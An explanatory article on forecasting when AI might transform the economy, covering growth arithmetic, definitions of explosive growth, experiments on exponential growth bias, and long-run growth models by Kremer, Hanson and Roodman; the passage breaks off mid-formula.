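# How to estimate how long AI will take to transform the economy

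## What is being timed, and the arithmetic of growth

Estimating how long artificial intelligence (AI) will take to transform the economy means estimating the time between today's AI systems and an economy that grows, or works, in a radically different way. Economists usually measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and gross world product is the sum of real GDP over all countries. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that gross world product has grown by about 3% a year since 1900.

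Forecasters disagree widely about what AI will do to this rate. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu reckons AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, thinks people might not even notice an increase that small. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several such predictions from AI insiders and reject them, at least for the next 10 to 15 years. The disagreement is partly real and partly a result of forecasters dating different events.

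### Capability, adoption and output

For AI to transform the economy, it has to become able to do the work (capability), firms and households have to use it (adoption, also called diffusion), and the economy's total production has to change (output). Each step takes its own time. An insurer that buys a system able to settle claims still has to connect it to its records, satisfy its regulator and find other work for its staff. National output then changes only in proportion to the share of it that comes from claims handling.

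Many well-known forecasts concern capability alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Their forecast covers one occupation at one firm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked survey respondents when machines could do every job, and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

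Moll and Imas are estimating when economic output will change. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% a year within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. The growth economist Charles Jones takes a similar position. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he accepts that capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects them to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. Someone could therefore expect both an early Automated Coder and Moll and Imas's 4–5% growth without contradiction.

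The source of disagreement depends on who is disagreeing, though. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, and found that views about AI's capability account for much of the gap between the two groups' expectations. More than half of the staff think that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of what they now do at work, while only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. So the two groups seem to agree roughly on what would follow from capable AI but disagree about how capable it will be. However, unemployment is a poor stand-in for output, so the answers provide little evidence about growth.

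Sorting forecasts by stage does not resolve every dispute either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, the same question about world growth, and rewarded them for understanding each other's arguments. The two groups finished further apart than they had started, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

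### Where the finish line is

Davidson's 2021 report uses the most demanding of the common growth thresholds. He defines "explosive growth" as gross world product growing by 30% a year, ten times the recent rate. He illustrates the scale with electrification, which lasted from 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. His colleague Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" slightly more loosely, as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could accelerate growth "by about an order of magnitude", which is roughly the same threshold.

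The Forecasting Research Institute's question used a lower threshold of more than 15% growth in a single year before 2100. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of an August 2026 wager that also uses 15%, but for US output per person and with a deadline of 2033. A single year of 15% growth makes the economy 15% larger, while sustaining 30% for ten years makes it nearly 14 times as large, so a forecaster might consider the first likely and the second very unlikely.

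Other definitions use the share of human work that AI can do instead of growth. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, times the interval between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflow, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. This accounts for some of the difficulty of adoption, but does not require that anyone has adopted the AI. Davidson considered timing the rise of GDP growth from 5% to 30% instead. He concedes that this is far easier to measure, but capabilities might explode while bottlenecks delayed the effect on GDP or kept it small. Task shares are harder to measure because no statistical office publishes them and the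 list of tasks changes as new ones appear in the economy.

Small changes in a task-based definition can move the forecast date by decades. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A long-running series of surveys sets a stricter test, "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", when all occupations are fully automatable. The two dates have been far apart in every round, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents put a 50% chance on every task within 45 years and on every occupation within 122. In the latest round, with answers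 from December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the researchers who ran it could not say why the gap is so large.

The share of tasks automated also doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of growth. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes simulations in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Reaching the 30% growth threshold takes roughly 50–70% of tasks. Epoch AI was surprised that its model produced such growth so far short of full automation. Moll and Imas would object to the model's assumptions, because they think fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, and they doubt that people will.

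### Growth rates, doublings and orders of magnitude

An economy that grows at a rate *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size after *t* years. Its doubling time is the *t* at which this expression reaches 2, or ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Romer, in *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, gives the usual shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage rate. At 7% a year an economy doubles in about ten years, and at 3.5% in about twenty. The shortcut slightly underestimates the doubling time at high rates. For 30% it gives 2.3 years, when the true figure is 2.6.

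An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, since 2^3.3 ≈ 10. If the doubling time is constant, growing tenfold takes about 3.3 times as long as doubling.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 116 | 1.3 |
| 7% | 10.2 | 34 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 16.5 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 51 |

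The 2% row roughly matches growth in the richest countries over the past 150 years. At 7%, as Harford points out, people who became parents at 30 could expect their children to grow up eight times richer than they are, because thirty years is enough time for three doublings. At 30%, the same eightfold increase takes about eight years.

Charts of growth usually use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Anything that grows at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher rate. US GDP per person since 1870 looks nearly straight on such a chart.

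Growth at a constant rate is exponential. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Exponential growth follows d*Y*/d*t* = *gY*, and a simple hyperbolic case follows d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*², where the growth rate, *aY*, is proportional to the quantity. In this case, if the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. These times add up to 40 years, so output in the equation becomes infinite at year 40. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some limit left out of the equation must slow growth before then.

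The two kinds of growth can be hard to tell apart early on. After 10 years, an exponential economy that doubles every 20 years is slightly larger than that hyperbolic one, at 1.41 times its starting size against 1.33. They are level at year 20, but by year 35 the exponential economy has grown 3.4-fold and the hyperbolic one eightfold. The choice of curve matters a lot for AI forecasts because economic history offers support for both. The full version of Davidson's 2021 report, from Open Philanthropy, compares steady 2% growth in US output per person with a curve fitted to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, which reaches infinity by 2047.

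### Levels before rates

Moll and Imas think people go wrong by guessing growth rates directly. They advise first estimating how much richer we will be in, say, 15 years, and then working out the rate. Taking the fifteenth root of the multiple and subtracting one gives the annual rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Being ten times as rich takes 16.6%, and at that rate another 15 years would make us a hundred times as rich as today. A prediction of growth in the high teens therefore implies gains of about this size, unless the growth soon stops.

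They add that growth will not rise suddenly, and that after a slow start it must be faster to reach the same level by the same date. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1% a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25%.

The exercise is a good way to check whether forecasters accept what their growth rates imply, but it is weaker as an argument that those rates are wrong. Moll and Imas say they are betting that most people would arrive at lower growth rates when asked this way. They may be right, but the lower rates need not be more accurate. Almost nobody has lived through a tenfold rise in income over 15 years, so intuition about it may simply reflect the past. Judging whether that is a bias or good sense requires evidence about AI and the economy, which the arithmetic cannot provide.

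### Distance divided by speed

Most quantitative forecasts of AI's arrival share one method. The forecaster picks a quantity that is growing, decides what value of it marks the end point, counts the orders of magnitude between here and there, and divides by the number gained each year:

years remaining = log₁₀(end value / current value) ÷ OOMs per year

The table above is a special case. An economy growing at 2% a year gains 0.0086 OOMs a year, so one OOM takes 116 years. AI forecasters mostly apply the method to quantities that grow far faster. Davidson's 2023 study uses effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 4 OOMs more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them. If human investment alone drives progress, at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, going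 from 20% to all tasks takes 8 years.

Dividing the gap by the speed is easy, but it is hard to know where the end point is, whether the speed will last, and whether the quantity measured is the one that matters. Davidson considers any gap from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, which would take 2 to 16 years to close at his rate of 0.5 OOMs a year. The end point is even less certain for Lifland and colleagues. They used to set it by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. They now say it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and even whether any finite horizon would be enough.

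Davidson's rate of 0.5 is an average. The rate starts near 0.7 and falls to about 0.4 once developers can no longer devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. When he added further bottlenecks, his estimate rose from 8 years to about 12. When he also let AI take over part of the research, it fell to about 5. The median across many combinations of assumptions, some with smaller gaps, was about 3 years. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) leaves open whether AI's effect on AI research will produce a runaway acceleration, a steeper trend or a one-time boost, or only help to keep the existing trend going.

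A forecaster can correctly estimate how far a quantity has to grow and how fast it is growing, but still be tracking the wrong quantity. Jones observes that the computing power on a desk today is about 100 million times what was available in the early 1970s, a comparison repeated in Money.it's *Perché l'impatto dell'AI sulla crescita economica sarà molto limitato?*. Over that rise of eight orders of magnitude, US growth stayed near 2% a year. Someone who foresaw the whole rise in 1970 and predicted a transformed growth rate from it would have been badly wrong.

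Counting GDP itself does not entirely remove the difficulty. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that at first produces only food and grows at 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows at 1%. Real GDP growth is the average of each good's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. As food becomes abundant, spending shifts to music and measured growth sinks towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the music, and the music as well. Trammell thinks the mismatch could be far larger once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves, with either prosperity or GDP exploding without the other.

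## Experiments on how people judge compound growth

Moll and Imas bet that people would choose lower growth rates if they first thought about how large the economy would become. Their bet relies on exponential growth bias, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. People who see a quantity growing by a steady percentage usually underestimate how large it will become. This bias could make people's forecasts about AI too high or too low. They may predict a high growth rate without realising how large an economy it implies, or see how fast an AI trend is rising without realising where it would lead if it continued.

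### Extending a series by intuition

In the best-known early experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people a yearly index of pollution that began in 1970 and asked them to estimate its 1979 value intuitively. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the series as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. These are powers of *e* rounded to whole numbers, so each is about 2.7 times the one before, and the tenth value, for 1979, is *e*^10, or 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

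*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes the error with a formula. If a quantity really multiplies by *e*^*b* at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by α*e*^(β*b*). For an accurate person, α and β are both 1. In the experiments, α was 1 or slightly more, but β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone would extend the pollution index as if it grew by 22% a year, and would expect it to rise from 148 to about 400 by 1979. That is less than the 613 they would get by adding the last yearly increase, 93, five more times. Showing people more of the series did not improve their estimates.

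Psychologists disagree about the exact shape of the error. Gregory Jones (1984) argues in *Perception of inflation* that a polynomial, such as a formula with the square or cube of time, describes people's answers better than an exponential with too small an exponent. Others treat people's beliefs as a mixture of the correct curve and a straight line. In all these accounts, people's guesses fall further below the true curve over time, so the error should be largest in long forecasts.

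### Household finance and epidemics

People seem to make the same error with their own money as they do in artificial tasks like the pollution index. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, measured it with surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Respondents estimated the total cost of buying something for $1,000 and repaying it in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 may conclude that the rate is 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off part of the loan every month and so owes much less than $1,000 for most of the year.

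Households with more of this bias borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans and investments, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics. This is a correlation, and people who misjudge interest rates may manage money badly for other reasons. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that the more biased households had lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to their income, as Stango and Zinman's model implied. This match slightly strengthens the case that the bias itself affects households' finances. Levy and Tasoff's own model of saving over a lifetime shows that the bias can, under certain conditions, lead people to save too little for retirement.

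*Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011) gives more direct evidence of the mistake. Most participants in its experiment on retirement savings expected the savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated the final balance.

The COVID-19 pandemic then gave researchers a case of exponential growth that nearly everyone was following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through Amazon's site for paid online tasks. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses traced too flat a curve, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth over the period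 by 45.7%.

### Education and confidence

Better education does not reliably protect people from the bias. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) tested 227 Swiss university students, most of them studying subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. They excluded students of mathematics, physics and similar subjects, so their results cannot show how mathematicians would do. But Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research that found the bias among more mathematically sophisticated people and among people with relevant experience of growth processes. One study they cite, Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), concerns how laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth.

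Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it either. Most of Schonger and Sele's students underestimated the faster of two epidemics, yet when asked at the end of the study, more than four-fifths of them said that most other participants had answered too low. Some may have thought of the bias only when they were asked this, after making their own estimates.

People also overestimate how well they judge compound growth. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants were overconfident in their ability to answer questions involving exponential growth, and even in their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019), participants strongly overestimated their accuracy even though they were paid for accurate answers.

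Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetic problems, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding what compounding does. They offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic, and the amount people would pay was almost unrelated to how much the help would have improved their answers. People's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have compounded a growth rate correctly, and someone who needs to do the calculation may see no reason to.

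### Doubling times and small steps

The students in Schonger and Sele's experiment read about a country with 974 infections and estimated, without a calculator, what the situation would be 30 days later. One group read the growth rate as a daily percentage, while the other read nearly the same rate as a doubling time.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given a percentage | Median answer, given a doubling time |
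|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the faster growth to the slower | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

At the slower rate, giving people doubling times almost removed the error. Only 41% of that group answered too low, compared with 65% of the group given percentages. At the faster rate, doubling times helped a lot, but the median answer was still far too low. People told that cases double every three days can count ten doublings in 30 days, but their median answer of 256,000 was roughly what eight doublings would give. Working from 26% a day is much harder, and that group's median answer of 15,000 was not far above the 8,600 or so cases they would get by adding 26% of the original 974 every day.

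The last question in the table, about slowing the growth, was the hardest. It also most resembles arguments about AI timelines, where both sides often accept that something is growing exponentially but disagree about the rate. The students could have answered it by subtracting their answer for slow growth from their answer for fast growth, but only 23% of the percentage group and 15% of the doubling-time group gave a figure that matched this difference. Most of the others gave a smaller one. So people who underestimate each of two growth paths may underestimate the gap between them by even more.

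Lammers and colleagues tried two other remedies. In their second study, they warned some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and told them that US cases were doubling every three days. These participants guessed more accurately about the past week than a control group did, though this only partly corrected the error. It is hard to tell how much the warning and the doubling time each helped, because the control group received neither.

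Their third study better isolates the effect of its remedy. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Some estimated the final figure directly, while others first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher, or about 2.7 times as large. Each step covered exactly one doubling, which made it nearly obvious that people should double their last number. The format might help less when the steps don't match the doubling time.

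Timmers and Wagenaar found that people also make considerably smaller errors when they see a falling series instead of a rising one. Even then, only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers gave answers that met the statistical standard.

### Linear and logarithmic graphs

Many charts of AI progress use a logarithmic scale. Windows on Theory says a well-known chart of the length of tasks AI can complete is remarkable mainly because its vertical axis is logarithmic. Whether such charts help depends on what the reader wants to work out.

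Logarithmic graphs can make it much harder to tell which of two increases is larger. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents the same count of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic graph, chosen at random. They asked whether deaths had risen more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12. About 84% of people who saw the linear graph answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. For an invented disease, their regression implies figures of 92% and 10%.

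A score of 10% is far worse than guessing between two periods, so the logarithmic graph must have misled people. This is probably because a logarithmic curve flattens when percentage growth slows, even if the number of new deaths each week is still rising. Readers who take the slope as the number of new deaths will pick the wrong week. They may not notice their mistake, since Romano and colleagues found that both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

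Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic graphs, estimates were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. At 34% a day, estimates were better with logarithmic graphs than with linear ones. At faster rates, the worst estimates came from linear graphs whose vertical axis ran up to 10,000, which squashed the early growth into the bottom. On logarithmic graphs, the range of the axis made no difference.

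Differences in method help reconcile the two experiments. Hutzler and colleagues recruited fairly well-educated volunteers through social media and explained logarithmic scales to them first. They also asked people to continue a line, whereas Romano and colleagues' question about the two weeks asked how much a number had increased. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that the 521 people they studied extended straight trends precisely and with little bias.

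*Is my visualization better than yours?* tested how well people describe the data on a graph and predict from it. People made errors when describing data on logarithmic graphs and when predicting from linear ones. A short lesson reduced both problems, more so for people with better mathematical training. Someone might therefore extend the line on a logarithmic chart of AI progress quite well but still misjudge how much the quantity would grow.

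The prediction task in Romano and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because participants did better with the linear graph there too. On April 18, US deaths stood at 39,014, and participants guessed the total for a week later. The average guess was 63,429 with the linear graph and 71,250 with the logarithmic one, both above the actual total of 54,256. A few enormous guesses can pull up an average, but even with the linear graph only about 41% of participants guessed within the range the researchers counted as accurate.

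### Five years of doubling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months. It doubles three times in the first year and reaches 8, an increase of 7. Someone who then adds 7 for each later year will get the following results.

| After | Adding the first year's increase | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 8 |
| 2 years | 15 | 64 |
| 3 years | 22 | 512 |
| 4 years | 29 | 4,096 |
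| 5 years | 36 | 32,768 |

After five years, the guess is too low by a factor of about 900. The quantity has grown by 4.5 orders of magnitude and the guess by only about 1.6. The two columns agreed at the end of the first year, so the person guessing had no reason then to suspect an error.

However, the right-hand column is correct only if the doubling time stays the same. If the quantity doubled every six months instead, it would reach 1,024 after five years, one thirty-second as much. If growth stopped after 21 months, the quantity would stay at about 38, and the naive guess of 36 would be nearly correct.

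Schonger and Sele told their students the growth rate, and Lammers and colleagues' first study asked about days that had already passed, so people who answered too low were simply wrong. The pollution index is less clear, because its "correct" answer assumes that the index would keep multiplying by 2.7 for five more years. A participant who expected something to stop it had a sensible reason to guess lower. Most things that grow exponentially eventually slow down, so a habit of guessing low may sometimes work better in forecasting than the experiments suggest.

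The epidemic itself shows that correct compounding can produce a badly wrong forecast. Lammers and colleagues put US infections at about 200,000 by the end of March 2020. Ten more doublings at three days each would have produced over 200 million infections by the end of April, more than half the population. Actual infections came nowhere near that number. By late April the death count was growing by 39% a week, doubling about every 15 days. Participants in the stepwise experiment who underestimated the growth implied by a three-day doubling time might therefore have come closer to the epidemic's actual course, despite getting the arithmetic wrong.

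### Whether AI insiders over-extrapolate

None of these experiments asked people to extend a trend in AI, but they suggest that outsiders could underestimate one. Moll and Imas suggest that people at AI companies make the opposite error, because they see AI rapidly changing the work around them and expect the same across the whole economy.

Some prominent insiders predict very fast growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who recommends "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year, but that seems uncharitable, because the quoted phrase doesn't say how long each doubling would take. One doubling over the decade would require growth of about 7% a year, and three would require about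 23%. Any of these rates would be extraordinary for a rich country, but they are very different predictions.

A few public predictions are also weak evidence of what insiders in general think. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed employees of AI companies, academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030 and annual US growth of 2.5%. If insiders routinely extended their own experience to the economy, the median AI employee should have given a higher figure than the median economist. But a median can hide a minority with extreme views, which may include the people who run the companies.

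The survey by Sacher and colleagues is somewhat more favourable to the idea. It found a link between people's expectations for their own job and for unemployment, which would appear if people were generalising from their own work. But someone who thinks AI is very capable would give both answers without generalising. The link was also about as strong among the public as among Anthropic's staff, so if it does reflect generalising, insiders are no more prone to it than anyone else, though they have more dramatic experiences to generalise from.

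A proper test would ask AI developers to forecast both their own productivity and output in industries they don't work in, and then check whether the forecasts of their own productivity were more accurate. Without such a test, the claim that insiders over-extrapolate is plausible but has little direct evidence. Sceptics could be over-extrapolating too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2026 survey, a number of economists doubt that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so before. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how well past growth predicts future growth.

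## What the long history of economic growth suggests

Over many centuries, economic growth has repeatedly risen beyond its earlier range. *Hyperbolic growth*, an online post, uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong to list how long world output took to double. The first doubling after year 0 took about 1,000 years, and the next three took 600, 200 and 100. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, though later ones have taken 20 years or more. Some economists doubt that a developed economy could grow by 10% a year because none has done so, but that record covers at most two centuries.

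In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. Growth in the United States, however, has been steady. Which pattern to expect depends on why world growth accelerated and whether the same cause still operates.

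### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation in *Population Growth and Technical Change* (1993). Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough or a field. If one farmer finds a better way to grow grain, everyone can copy it. The extra food lets the population grow, and a larger population finds the next idea sooner because more people might think of it. Davidson illustrates this by supposing that every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small early population might need 3,000 years to come up with 100 ideas, a larger one 1,000 years, and a still larger one 300.

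A simple version of the mathematics shows why growth speeds up. Suppose land is fixed and output equals *AP*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is the population and α is less than 1. If income per person stays near subsistence, population has to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If technology also improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, then population grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The general form is

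growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. Growth is exponential when *B* is 0 and hyperbolic when *B* is above 0. Kremer fitted an equation of this kind to population estimates that run from a million years ago to 1960. As Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer's estimate of *B* was 1.22, so doubling the population would multiply its growth rate by about 2.3.

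Kremer also offered evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. He compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which were isolated from one another 10,000 years ago. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 matched their ranking by initial population. Five regions can be ordered in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But the more populous regions were also larger and may have had more useful plants and animals, so population may not be the reason. Davidson lists this as a question for further research.

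### Hanson's growth phases

Kremer's loop implies that the growth rate rose fairly smoothly. The economist Robin Hanson instead describes history as a few long phases, each with its own constant growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted three phases to estimates of world output since two million BCE. The last column of the table compares output at the end of each phase with what the earlier phases alone would have produced.

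| Phase | Years to double | Became dominant | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | about 480 |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | about 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | at least 590 |

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson got a third ratio by comparing growth under hunting with the earlier growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next phase.

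The three answers agree closely, but there are only three, and one comes from biology. Hanson also tried adding four exponential phases together, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. That version gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he suggested one month to four years, but in the December 2000 version he suggested a doubling time measured in days.

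The date of the next phase is even less certain. If industry multiplied output only as much as hunting or farming did, the next phase should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson tested his method by fitting both models only to data up to 1900. The four-phase model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the changeover to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020.

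His preferred version also predicted faster recent growth than actually occurred. In its formula, farming and industry have equal influence on growth at the changeover, which it places around 2020, so growth then should be the average of their rates. Farming's rate is close to zero and industry's is about 11% a year, so the average is between 5% and 6%. Davidson puts world growth over the two decades before 2021 at about 3.5%. Either the changeover is later than predicted again, or industry's true doubling time is longer than 6.3 years, in which case a next phase based on the same ratios would be slower too.

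### Roodman's model

David Roodman, who wrote his paper while at Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbolic equation and added random shocks:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + δ + random shock

Here *y* is gross world product and δ covers steady outside influences such as depreciation. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted one smooth curve to the data and treated the gaps as errors. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy, which changes all later growth. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

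Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling world output would therefore raise its growth rate by nearly half. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, and it gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never explodes. Davidson used the model to estimate the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% chance of a date between 2034 and 2065.

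This range is only as reliable as the equation behind it. Roodman reports that most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted from earlier data. If the model's random shocks were the right size, only about a fifth would fall there. The model may exaggerate how random history was, or historians' reconstructions may be smoother than what actually happened.

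The model also fits the recent past poorly. Growth was faster than it predicts during the industrial revolution and has been slower since 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth in the last half-century lagged far behind the long-run trend. According to Davidson, models of this type typically imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year. His alternative model, which started from the actual rate, predicted explosive growth about 40 years later.

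Roodman sees the forecast of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal prediction. In another version of the paper's abstract, he notes that explosive growth can turn into collapse if natural resources also depend on economic activity.

### How much the ancient data can show

Nobody measured economic output in 5000 BCE, so DeLong estimated it from population figures and an assumed relationship between population growth and income per person. His early figures for world output are therefore largely population estimates converted to output, and the population figures are very uncertain. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and DeLong relied on a 1960 article's population estimates for three dates. Hanson replaced these with two newer estimates based partly on genetic evidence.

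Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500. His own checks suggested that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution, but Ben Garfinkel reached a different conclusion in his longer analysis, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. In comments on that analysis, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that we may learn no more from sophisticated mathematics than from an informal debate.

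If growth was flat until about 1500, the record contains one large acceleration around the industrial revolution, which most papers on very long-run growth emphasise. This would greatly weaken the evidence for Kremer's loop. The record would still show that growth can rise far beyond its previous range, but we cannot infer from a single jump when to expect another or how large it would be.

### How the loop broke

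In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the hyperbolic equation to 2,000 years of population data. They announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Open Philanthropy.

In richer countries, people began having fewer children around 1880, even as their incomes rose. New ideas now mostly made people richer, rather than adding many more people who could have ideas. On Kremer's account, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and in the leading economies it did. *Modeling the human trajectory*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), cautions that other slowdowns in history each ended with a burst of innovation. But those slowdowns didn't involve people choosing smaller families as they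 grew richer, so they are a weak reason to expect this one to end by itself.

Roodman's equations help explain why population matters so much. With his illustrative numbers, the condition for runaway growth is approximately

σ + 1/(1 − φ) > 1

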